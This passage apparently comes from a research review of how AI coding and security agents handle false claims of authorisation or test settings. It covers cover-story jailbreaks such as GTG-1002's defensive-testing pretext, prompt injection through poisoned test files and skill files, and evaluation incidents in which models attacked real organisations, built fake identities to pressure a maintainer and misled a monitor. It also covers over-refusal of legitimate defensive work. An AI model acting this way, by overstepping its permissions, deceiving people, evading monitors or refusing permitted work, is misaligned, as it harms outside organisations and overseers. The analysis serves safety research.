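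Three models account for the overall fall. Full answers dropped from 72 to 37 out of 75 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 67 to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 46 to 15 for MiniMax M2.5. They rose from 44 to 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 39 to 46 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The increases for the two GPT models partly reflect the provider's filter, which blocked 29 direct requests to them but none when the same tasks came at the end of a conversation. The published totals imply that 14 of those 29 tasks then received a full answer. For a company that relies on such a filter, this result is more worrying than the average.

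Sonnet 4.6 became less cautious rather than more in the Copilot sessions that Kumar and Maple ran. This may be because the coding session presented harmful text as data to fill in, whereas Yang and colleagues kept the security task in view throughout. A conversation may alert a model to harm or distract the model from it, depending on the conversation's content.

Yang and colleagues found references to the earlier exchanges in 57 of 105 answers that had changed from full compliance to refusal when the example had been reviewed, but in only 14 of 298 that remained compliant. This fits the idea that a conversation can help a model recognize the combined purpose of a series of requests, but it doesn't explain why benign questions also received fewer full answers. The final request also asked for *another* version, which could have changed how the models interpreted it.

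### How a request without a purpose can count as harmful

If a request doesn't state its purpose and its steps have honest uses, researchers need some other reason to label it harmful in a benchmark. The simplest is that they know the plan behind it. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, divides eight attacks that a novice might attempt into steps that look benign. The harmful label applies to the whole attack, but a model may receive one step without the rest, and complying with that step could be entirely reasonable.

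Xu and colleagues instead look for a harmful capability in the request itself and use language models to confirm it. Requiring several model judges to agree helps guard against errors specific to one model, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen malicious-code collections and found that a recurring weakness was the lack of human labels for calibrating such judges. None of the collections reported a standard statistic of agreement between annotators on its refusal labels.

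Ma and colleagues used human experts, who labelled each step of a task separately. Searching for a person's public profile counted as harmless even if a later step used the result for a deceptive email. The experts agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they were checking labels that an automated system had already suggested, and they could see the task's category, such as financial fraud, which an agent has to decide without. Labelling each step separately also does little to help identify a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination.

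Yang and colleagues considered what an answer to each of their 150 questions would enable, and they treated claims of authorisation as unverified. In one question, a person who claimed to be testing their own website asked how a password-guessing program could make its attempts appear to come from several sources. Three experts classified the question as high-risk and agreed that a model should refuse, because the method would bypass a limit on login attempts. The person may well have been telling the truth, and the benchmark would then count a false refusal as correct.

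The three experts independently reviewed 300 candidates and kept only those they all accepted after discussion. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the disputed cases, where agents most need guidance. Another weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the answers, including its own. The experts confirmed its grades for 200 answers, none from the test with the longer conversation.

The kind of output requested can affect refusal rates too. Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests to explain harmful techniques but fewer of the matching requests to write the code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. (They wrote that the models had lower rates of "complying" with the code requests, which is impossible if the models already refused almost every explanation.) The figures come from their unpublished benchmark, so other researchers can't yet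 check how well the pairs matched. If the gap is real, a model's refusal rate on a collection of requests could be higher simply because the collection includes more requests for explanations.

Linder and colleagues make the judgement behind a label explicit. Their experts ignored the stated intent and rated five properties of each request:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm the attack could do
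- how much expertise the work demands
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. They rate the Windows request as less risky and much more common among honest users, although existing classifications of attack techniques put both in the same category. An organisation could therefore permit the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one without knowing who is asking.

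Linder and colleagues call the ratings' estimates of legitimate use highly subjective and recommend basing them on collected data. The ratings also cover only one request at a time, so an attacker can evade them by dividing the work into small pieces, as happened in an espionage campaign in 2025. For coding agents, a request to write a script and a request to run it can receive the same ratings on all five properties. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction, which would let an organisation permit an agent to write a security test but leave the decision to run it to a person.

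## False test settings in real incidents

Agents have attacked real organisations after receiving false information about their setting. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers lied about who they were and what the work was for. In evaluations that the company disclosed in 2026, the instructions mistakenly described a closed simulation, although the agents could reach the internet.

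Calling an attack a test can mean that the system's owner has agreed to it or that the system isn't real. The espionage group lied about having permission, whereas the evaluation instructions were wrong about which systems were real.

### An intrusion presented as defensive testing

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

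The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting past the model's training. A genuine security test also attacks real systems, so the operators didn't need to pretend the targets were fake, only that they had permission to attack them.

The attackers also used software to split each intrusion into small technical jobs, which looked legitimate in isolation, and give them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused the same jobs without the cover story, or how Claude responded to the whole plan when the cover story was included. It is therefore unclear from this campaign how much the false claim contributed.

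Anthropic says the operators "convinced" Claude, but it published none of the model's reasoning, and some of the later work should have raised doubts. At one technology company, Claude extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value. A tester might copy a few records to prove that a break-in was possible, but would have little reason to rank a client's data that way. Anthropic says Claude carried out the individual jobs without access to the broader malicious context. It also says Claude kept track of operations over several days, but it doesn't explain how much of the overall pattern was visible to any one instance.

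Based on the pace and volume of requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures effort, not how many attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to exploitation and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of human attention.

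Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operation. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent several requests per second. A provider can notice this kind of pattern across an account even when each request looks like routine security work, but Anthropic noticed it too late to prevent the successful intrusions. It then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations.

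### Attackers posing as competition entrants

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a similar case involving Google's model Gemini. An attacker with links to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that was already compromised, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, and Gemini gave information that could help someone exploit the system. Google says the attacker kept using the capture-the-flag story for several weeks.

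This is close to a before-and-after comparison, because the same person asked the same system for help both times. But it is only one exchange, and Google did not publish the two requests in full. The requests may have differed in other ways, or Gemini might have answered a second request even without the story. Mouzouni's trials are better evidence of the wording's effect, because a capture-the-flag sentence affected some models and not others. The Google case shows that a real attacker found the story useful enough to keep using it.

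Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes an Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, that encountered safety responses from Gemini while developing malware. Its members claimed to be students working on a final university project, or said they were writing a paper. Google does not report how well either story worked. TEMP.Zagros also gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's operations.

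In these cases Gemini answered questions in a conversation, and Google doesn't say whether the answers helped the attackers' programs work. Google also notes that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a genuine competitor.

### A simulation with an open connection

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

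Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target. The instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the misuse filters it applies to released models, as is usual in such evaluations.

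In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity. The table summarises the four incidents.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it described them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
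| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems near its assigned target on the network | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

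All four models described real systems as legitimate targets, but only two described those systems as simulated. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, arguing that the false instructions had led the models to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It now attributes the attacks partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

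### Replaying the decisions

Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by restarting the models from selected points in the transcripts with some of the evidence changed, which allowed a comparison that the incidents alone did not.

One set of replays began just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package. When the researchers added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Telling the model outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

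If the model had attacked only because it believed the system was fake, signs that the system was real should have made it more cautious. That belief therefore seems unlikely to explain all of its behaviour. However, a model that mentions that a system might be real may still consider this improbable, so the replays don't prove that it was willing to knowingly attack a real system.

In another test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. Only 1% of the model's actions during the incident were followed by a clear statement from the model that the new evidence pointed to a real system. Anthropic interprets the gap as evidence of biased reasoning.

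But the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has a reason to interpret ambiguous output as part of a simulation. Some of the gap may therefore come from the false statement itself. The edits to the Mythos 5 transcript came after this statement and left it in place. Running the whole exercise with and without the false statement would better test its effect.

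The replays suggest that Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was permitted to do, rather than whether the company was real. The table gives the share of replays in which the model interacted with the real company's systems.

| Information added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Took more intrusive action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% |
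| A notice on the company's system prohibiting access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the attacks, but evidence that access was prohibited greatly reduced them. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission. In the original run, it had not tried to check whether it was authorised.

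The internal research model stopped after it recognised a real company, which Anthropic cautiously presented in July as a sign that newer models might respond better. But in replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been partly luck. Replacing the company's name and other details with fictional ones lowered the rate to zero, which suggests that recognising a real company mattered, even if it was rarely enough to make the model stop.

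This model had also lost access to its assigned target, because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic gave it a way to end an impossible task without a penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering the problem. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. The inability to give up appears to have contributed to some of the attacks, separately from any false belief about the setting.

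Mythos 5 was more likely to stop when reminded of the rules, but the effect faded. It stopped in 90% of replays when a user message restricting it to its named targets came immediately before its next step, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A statement about permission at the start of a task may therefore have less influence after hours of work.

Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning. In this case the agent, rather than its user, supplied the false explanation.

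The auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the internal model's work looked unusually like an ordinary competition exercise, which the classifier has instructions not to block. An exemption for legitimate security work can therefore let through an attack on the wrong system.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. The exercise was in fact a simulation, so these results don't show how often the models would attack real organisations. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad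 behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

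AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' misuse filters. It had not specifically told the agents not to use the internet for anything else or try to manipulate people. In Anthropic's evaluations, by contrast, the instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet connection.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team detected unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm outside the tests.

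Published sources do not establish whether the agent thought these people were part of the exercise. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), the agent appeared to believe mistakenly that the project was connected to its task. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* says that Mythos 5 concluded from coincidences that two unrelated developers and their projects belonged to the exercise. But AISI says it can't be certain when the agent knew it was acting in the real world, and describes its findings on this point as mixed.

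The false identities are also inconclusive, since an agent might deceive characters in an exercise as readily as it would deceive real people. This incident should not count as evidence for or against the effect of a test frame.

AISI points to other causes. The exercise was difficult, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the full explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had enough information to solve the exercise properly.

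### What incidents add to experiments

Unlike most experiments, these incidents affected outsiders. Organisations lost control of data, and a maintainer had to recognise an attack in progress. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, much longer than a typical benchmark task. A single well-documented incident can prove that such an outcome is possible.

Incidents can also reveal combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test. Before these evaluations went wrong, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one to its pre-release checks.

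But we cannot tell from incidents how often a false setting causes harm. The AISI totals imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates come from one unusual set-up, and no comparison group received a different description. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

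Anthropic's first search found six runs among 141,006, but dividing one by the other would give a misleading rate. The search missed some runs that had internet access, and in many of the runs it covered, the agent may never have encountered a real target. For the espionage campaign, Anthropic does not report how many requests were refused. There is also no count of attackers who told a similar story, were refused and gave up.

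Which incidents are known also depends on who looks for them and what they choose to publish. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the January incident went unnoticed until August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation announced further cases on the same day as AISI. Such a cluster of announcements may reflect more searching as well as more incidents.

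Most of the accounts come from organisations describing failures of their own products or tests. In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test set-up, but about six weeks later it gave an explanation less favourable to its models. The company has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Outsiders can now check the claims about Mythos 5 against its recorded actions, but they have no comparable record for the espionage campaign.

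## Project files that present an operation as a routine check

A project's files can make a harmful operation look routine, so an agent may run it while doing ordinary work for a well-meaning user. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in copies of real software projects. The code ran far more often when users asked an agent to run the project's tests than when they asked it to fix a bug. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) listed harmful commands as preliminary checks in instruction files. Two agents usually announced that they would run these commands and rarely called them unsafe.

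### Running the tests of a poisoned project

Anyone who downloads a software project also downloads its tests and set-up files, which contain code. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can change those files even in a well-known project. The next person to run the tests also runs the attacker's code.

The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, CIPR ("Coding In Poisoned Repos"), has 1,920 instances based on 20 open-source projects in four programming languages. It combines four tasks with four styles of wording (one plain and three informal) and three sets of standing instructions. The planted code tried to send a file from the machine to an outside server. A stand-in for that server recorded whether the file arrived, so each success is a verified execution. Another model read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had identified the planted code as suspicious.

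The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4.

| Task | Where the code was planted | Data sent out (%) | Agent raised an alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5 | 9.4 |
| Set up the project | Configuration file | 24.9 | 34.9 |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6 | 1.3 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the largest difference between tasks as 4.5-fold, but 45.5% is 5.3 times 8.6%. In runs without extra standing instructions, the rates were 44.7% and 4.4%, a tenfold difference.

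Running tests is risky whatever the agent thinks of the files. In the runs without extra instructions, the agent opened the planted file in 72.3% of the 159 cases in which it ran tests. The published percentages imply that data also left the machine in 12 of the 44 cases in which the agent never opened the file. The agent couldn't have refused to run the code because of something it hadn't read, and a programmer who typed the same test command would have run the same code.

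### Equipment to run or files to check

The agent often failed to object even when it had opened the planted file. When it had opened the file, data left the machine in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of set-ups, and the agent raised an alarm in 11.3% of test runs and 35.7% of set-ups. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent treats test files as tools to run and configuration files as material to audit. In a matched pair of runs on one project, the agent spotted a suspicious entry in the configuration file during set-up and warned the user. When asked to run the tests, it read the planted test file but didn't mention it, and kept running the tests and fixing errors.

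The comparison changes both the task and the kind of file that contains the planted code. An unexpected network command may stand out more in a configuration file than in test code, which often opens connections for legitimate reasons. Putting the same code in a file that both tasks use would show whether the task or the file made the difference.

The comparison between running tests and fixing bugs doesn't have this problem, since the code was in a test file both times. Zhu and colleagues explain the lower success rate differently here. In their account, an agent fixing a bug inspects and changes selected parts of a project, so it is less likely to execute the planted file directly. The agent has less contact with the danger but isn't more suspicious of it. The low alarm rate of 1.3% fits this explanation, but the researchers haven't tested it, since they don't report how often the agent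 opened or ran the planted file while fixing bugs.

One pair of runs shows how much the outcome depends on whether the agent reaches the planted code. Given the full version of a request, an agent made 52 tool calls, including six test commands, and reached the code. Given a very short version of the same request, it made 37 calls, including two test commands, and never reached it.

### The same tasks with other agents

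Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other combinations of agent and model, without extra standing instructions. Each cell gives the percentage of runs in which data left the machine, then the percentage in which the agent raised an alarm.

| Task | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 44.7 / 8.2 | 41.9 / 10.6 | 13.1 / 2.5 | 12.2 / 11.5 |
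| Set up the project | 29.6 / 30.9 | 23.8 / 36.2 | 12.2 / 21.8 | 7.6 / 20.1 |
| Add a feature | 11.9 / 1.2 | 15.6 / 0.6 | 5.0 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 2.5 |
| Fix a bug | 4.4 / 1.2 | 10.6 / 3.8 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 0.7 |

Running tests had the highest attack rate in all four configurations, although in OpenCode and Claude Code its lead over set-up is small enough to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues write that it also had the lowest alarm rate in all four, but their figures support this only in comparison with set-up.

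GPT-5.4 leaked data in 22.6% of all runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, so the harness seems to matter a great deal. The researchers call Claude Code the most resistant agent, but their inventory of runs lists no completed tasks for it in 610 attempts, which may be a recording error. The inventory also lists a 36.8% completion rate for Codex, while another table lists 64.3% for the same condition. Without reliable completion figures, it is hard to tell whether an agent with a low attack rate was careful or just did less work.

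### Informal wording and security rules

The three informal styles came from prompts that programmers had posted on social media. One was chatty and vague, one extremely short and one full of typing errors. Short requests lowered the attack rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. The researchers explain this in two incompatible ways. In one passage they say the agent explores more and discovers the planted files, and in another they say it does less and never reaches them. Alarms also fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.6%, which favours the second explanation.

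The effect may not be real. Its p-value was 0.036, which is weak evidence when the researchers compared three styles with the plain request. They had also picked the three styles out of fifteen that differed most from the plain request in a preliminary trial on part of the same benchmark. Typing errors made no significant difference to the attack rate, though the researchers suspect that they suppress alarms.

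The standing instructions included skills, which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job. Some runs had ordinary skills, and others had the same skills plus security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. The rules raised the alarm rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, which could be chance. In the test-running task alone, the average alarm rate across the four wordings rose from 8.1% to 11.9%, and the average attack rate fell from 48.8% to 43.1%.

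Zhu and colleagues say that the alarm often comes too late to stop the code, though they don't report how often. Some rules also required the agent to ask for confirmation before making network requests. This requirement could do little in the experiment, because the agents ran fully autonomously, with nobody to answer.

### Harmful commands listed as preliminary checks

In CIPR, the planted code ran as part of a task the user had requested. Skill files can go further by giving the agent a separate instruction and a false explanation of its purpose. Programmers get skills from public marketplaces, open-source projects and colleagues, often without checking them as they would other software. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 publicly shared skills, of which 157 were confirmed as malicious, or about one in 630.

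They ran their study with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers use coding agents. They took 471 commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack techniques for testing a system's defences. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Every file presented its command as a mandatory step before any other work. The user then asked the agent to build a simple web application, to review the project's files first and to carry out any necessary steps.

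The two agents were Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both could run commands without approval and had 120 seconds for each run. Yang and colleagues report that skill files "exploited" Gemini CLI in 95.5% to 96.1% of completed runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote by three model judges, and the higher one includes a correction for clear statements of intent that the judges missed.

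Gemini CLI's rate stayed between 95.5% and 96.8% regardless of which model wrote the description. But every file called the command a preliminary check, so the study can't show how much that framing contributed to the rates. Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound on the risk from skill files because a preliminary check is a mild disguise. They also concede that a different frame could produce materially different rates, which might be lower.

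### Saying yes and running the command

In these rates, a run counts as exploited if the agent said it would run the command, whether or not it did. A separate check found evidence of execution in only one of the 5,629 completed runs.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sandbox, which restricted changes, and the time limit, which cut the agents off before the command finished. Yet they chose a limit of 120 seconds because it had given both agents enough time to either run the command or decline it in preliminary runs, so the time limit does not fully explain the result. The check may also have missed some executions, and some agents may have announced a step and never taken it, much like the execution misses in the ablation by Ge and colleagues.

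Even the stated intention was hard to identify in Qwen Code's transcripts. Three judges, working separately, put the rate of stated intention at 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4%, and they agreed no more than expected by chance. Qwen Code often mentioned the preliminary check and then started on the web application without clearly committing to run the check. One of the researchers labelled 180 of the disputed Qwen transcripts by hand without seeing the judges' votes. The estimate from these labels, 70.9%, is close to the majority vote, but like the judges' rates, it measures intention.

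Some commands should also have looked more alarming than others. Those for exploring a system account for 956 of the runs, and some of them might appear in an honest set-up step. Qwen Code agreed to 87.2% of the commands for gaining access to a system, but only 56.2% of those for disrupting or destroying data and 38.5% of those for sending data out. Gemini CLI agreed to at least 87.9% in every category, including 95.5% of the commands for sending data out.

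### Why the other attacks failed

An attack can fail even when the agent doesn't recognise it. The researchers used what the agent had written to sort the 843 runs that did not count as exploited.

| What the agent did | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the preliminary check | 44 | 377 |
| Mentioned it, but neither agreed nor declined to run it | 50 | 186 |
| Declined it as unsafe | 17 | 95 |
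| Declined it as irrelevant to the web application | 0 | 74 |
| Total | 111 | 732 |

Only 112 runs contained an explicit safety refusal, which is 13.3% of the failed attacks and 1.99% of all completed runs. In half of the failed attacks, the agent never mentioned the check. It may have overlooked the instruction, in which case a small change to the file or a more thorough agent could let the attack succeed.

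The 74 cases in which Qwen Code declined the check as irrelevant are more encouraging. The agent only had to notice that the command had nothing to do with building a web application, which it could do without recognising an attack. This fits Mouzouni's proposal that an agent's conduct depends on whether it considers an action part of its task. It may also help explain why Qwen Code was more cautious about sending data out, which Yang and colleagues attribute to such commands falling outside a local coding job. Checking for relevance would be much less useful in CIPR, where the planted code ran inside the tests the user had asked for.

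People often use coding agents to review outside code for security problems. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that Claude Code and Codex could be led to run malicious code from a project while reviewing it.

### What carries over to a dishonest user

Attackers who plant poisoned files and users who lie both exploit agents' tendency to accept an operation that looks like a normal part of software work. The studies of planted files therefore make it more plausible that a user's invented test would also succeed, but they don't measure how often, because the explanation comes from a different source. An agent has reason to give its user's instructions more weight than a sentence in a downloaded file, so the acceptance rates could differ in either direction once developers train agents to treat the two differently.

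When the user is honest, the agent can compare an instruction in a file with what the user requested. For example, a user who asks for a web application has not asked the agent to switch off the system's logs. This comparison fails when the user is dishonest, because that user wants the harmful operation. Such a user can also write the false explanation into a project file and ask the agent to follow the file. The file would look the same as one planted by a stranger, but the user would approve any instruction in it.

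An approval prompt lets an honest user stop an unusual command from a skill file. But if malicious code is hidden in a test file, the prompt may show only the ordinary command that starts the tests the user just asked for. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier would have much the same problem, because it never receives the contents of the test file.

Checking files before the agent uses them addresses the untrusted party more directly. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies treat outside skill files like unverified programs, and propose a scanner that compares each skill's description with what its commands would do. Zhu and colleagues suggest reviewing configuration and test files before execution, and stopping the agent automatically as soon as it raises an alarm. Neither team tested these ideas. Both benchmarks contain only poisoned files, so they can't be used to measure how often such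 checks would interrupt a project whose tests and preliminary steps are legitimate.

A company can look up who wrote a file, where it came from and when it last changed, and can remove it if it turns out to be malicious. A user's false explanation gives the company less to inspect, because scanning the project can't establish what the user is authorized to do.

Some protections work regardless of who is lying. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI blames set-ups that give one process access to untrusted data, sensitive systems and a command line, and recommends separating the three. The AI Now Institute is more pessimistic, arguing that models can't reliably distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions and advising organisations not to use agents at all in sensitive settings such as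 national security.

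## Legitimate testing that agents refuse

Legitimate testing can require an agent to delete files, crash a program or attack a system. An agent that declined every such request could avoid much of the harm described so far, but it would also refuse these tests. If an agent refuses to help an engineer check a security repair, for example, the engineer may skip the check and release software that still has the flaw.

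*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can switch to a model without safety training, while a defender often has to use the model an employer has approved. The paper also warns, without testing it, that an agent working alone can't reword a refused request as a person would, and might leave a machine half secured and report the job as complete.

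The argument about attackers is only partly right. The espionage group GTG-1002 had to invent a cover story to use Claude Code, which suggests that safety training makes at least some attacks harder. That is still a bad tradeoff if the same training makes agents refuse to help defenders during a break-in.

### Requests from a defence competition

Campbell and colleagues examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students asked for help with tasks such as analysing malware and configuring firewalls. Because the competition permitted this work, the researchers count every refusal as a false refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each answered in a single message and did not act as agents.

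A program labelled an answer as a refusal if the answer contained any phrase from a list. The table gives the published rates and the number of prompts in each group, calculated from the percentages.

| Prompts | Labelled as refused (%) | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2 | 2,390 |
| With a security term | 30.5 | 118 |
| Without a security term | 11.2 | 2,272 |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8 | about 130 |
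| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6 | about 2,260 |
| Security term and sign of authorisation | 50.0 | 10 |
| Security term only | 28.7 | 108 |

Prompts with at least one of the eleven security terms, which include "exploit", "payload" and "shell", had 2.72 times the refusal rate of the rest. The rest were all the other requests from the competition, including routine ones, although Campbell and colleagues call them "semantically equivalent". Part of the difference may therefore come from the tasks rather than the words.

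These words also cannot explain most of the refusals, since about 255 of the 291 were of prompts that contained none of them. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827, while one using only the security terms and signs of authorisation scored 0.572. They conclude that the models react to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which defensive work can hardly avoid.

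The refusal labels are unreliable. Three of the researchers checked 100 answers that the program had labelled as refusals and 100 that it had not. The published agreement figures imply that 35 of the first group were not refusals and five of the second group were. Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds because of the false positives. But the full collection contains far more answers not labelled as refusals, so even a low rate of missed refusals adds many to the total. At the same error rates, the true total would be about 294, almost the same as the 291 reported.

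The errors are a bigger problem for the comparisons because the program counted phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for" as signs of refusal, and a helpful explanation of malware could easily contain either. This may have inflated the refusal rate for prompts with security terms and the 34.3% reported for malware analysis. System hardening, which means making a computer's settings more secure, had the highest refusal rate of any task at 43.8%.

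### Saying that the work is authorised

Stating that the work was authorised did not appear to help. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with a sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

The evidence that these claims make refusal *more* likely is weak. A prompt counted as showing a sign of authorisation if it mentioned "pentest", "our network" or "defender", and the last would also match Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Students may also have been more likely to mention the competition when they asked for something risky. The 50.0% refusal rate for prompts with both a security term and a sign of authorisation is five refusals out of ten, too few to show that the combination matters.

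To separate the effect of the claimed authorisation from that of the task, the researchers had a model remove the signs of authorisation and sent the prompts again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or by about ten refusals. However, they describe rewording the prompts that the models had refused. Retrying only those prompts could lower the rate even without rewording, because models' answers can vary between attempts. Resending the original prompts would have shown how much of the fall was due to this variation.

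A claimed purpose may also have the opposite effect, as it apparently did when an attacker told Gemini about a capture-the-flag exercise.

The three models in the study date from 2024, so its rates may not apply to newer agents. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across leading models. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security writer describes asking Claude Code to explain the installation script of a malicious package that targeted Claude Code itself. The agent refused and linked to Anthropic's usage policy. The writer reconstructed the request from memory, and one case can't show how often this happens.

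### When a refusal counts as safe

Many safety benchmarks count any refusal as a success, which rewards an agent for declining work it could have done safely. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It puts agents in 716 project workspaces with a reasonable user request and a hazard in the work. The hazard may be a planted instruction, a dangerous shortcut or a warning the agent has to find in the project's files.

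If an agent stops for safety reasons before causing harm, a model judge checks whether the agent could have safely finished the work or at least made useful progress. If so, the refusal counts as "incapable", the same as failing the task. Only a refusal with no clear safe alternative counts as a "safe refusal".

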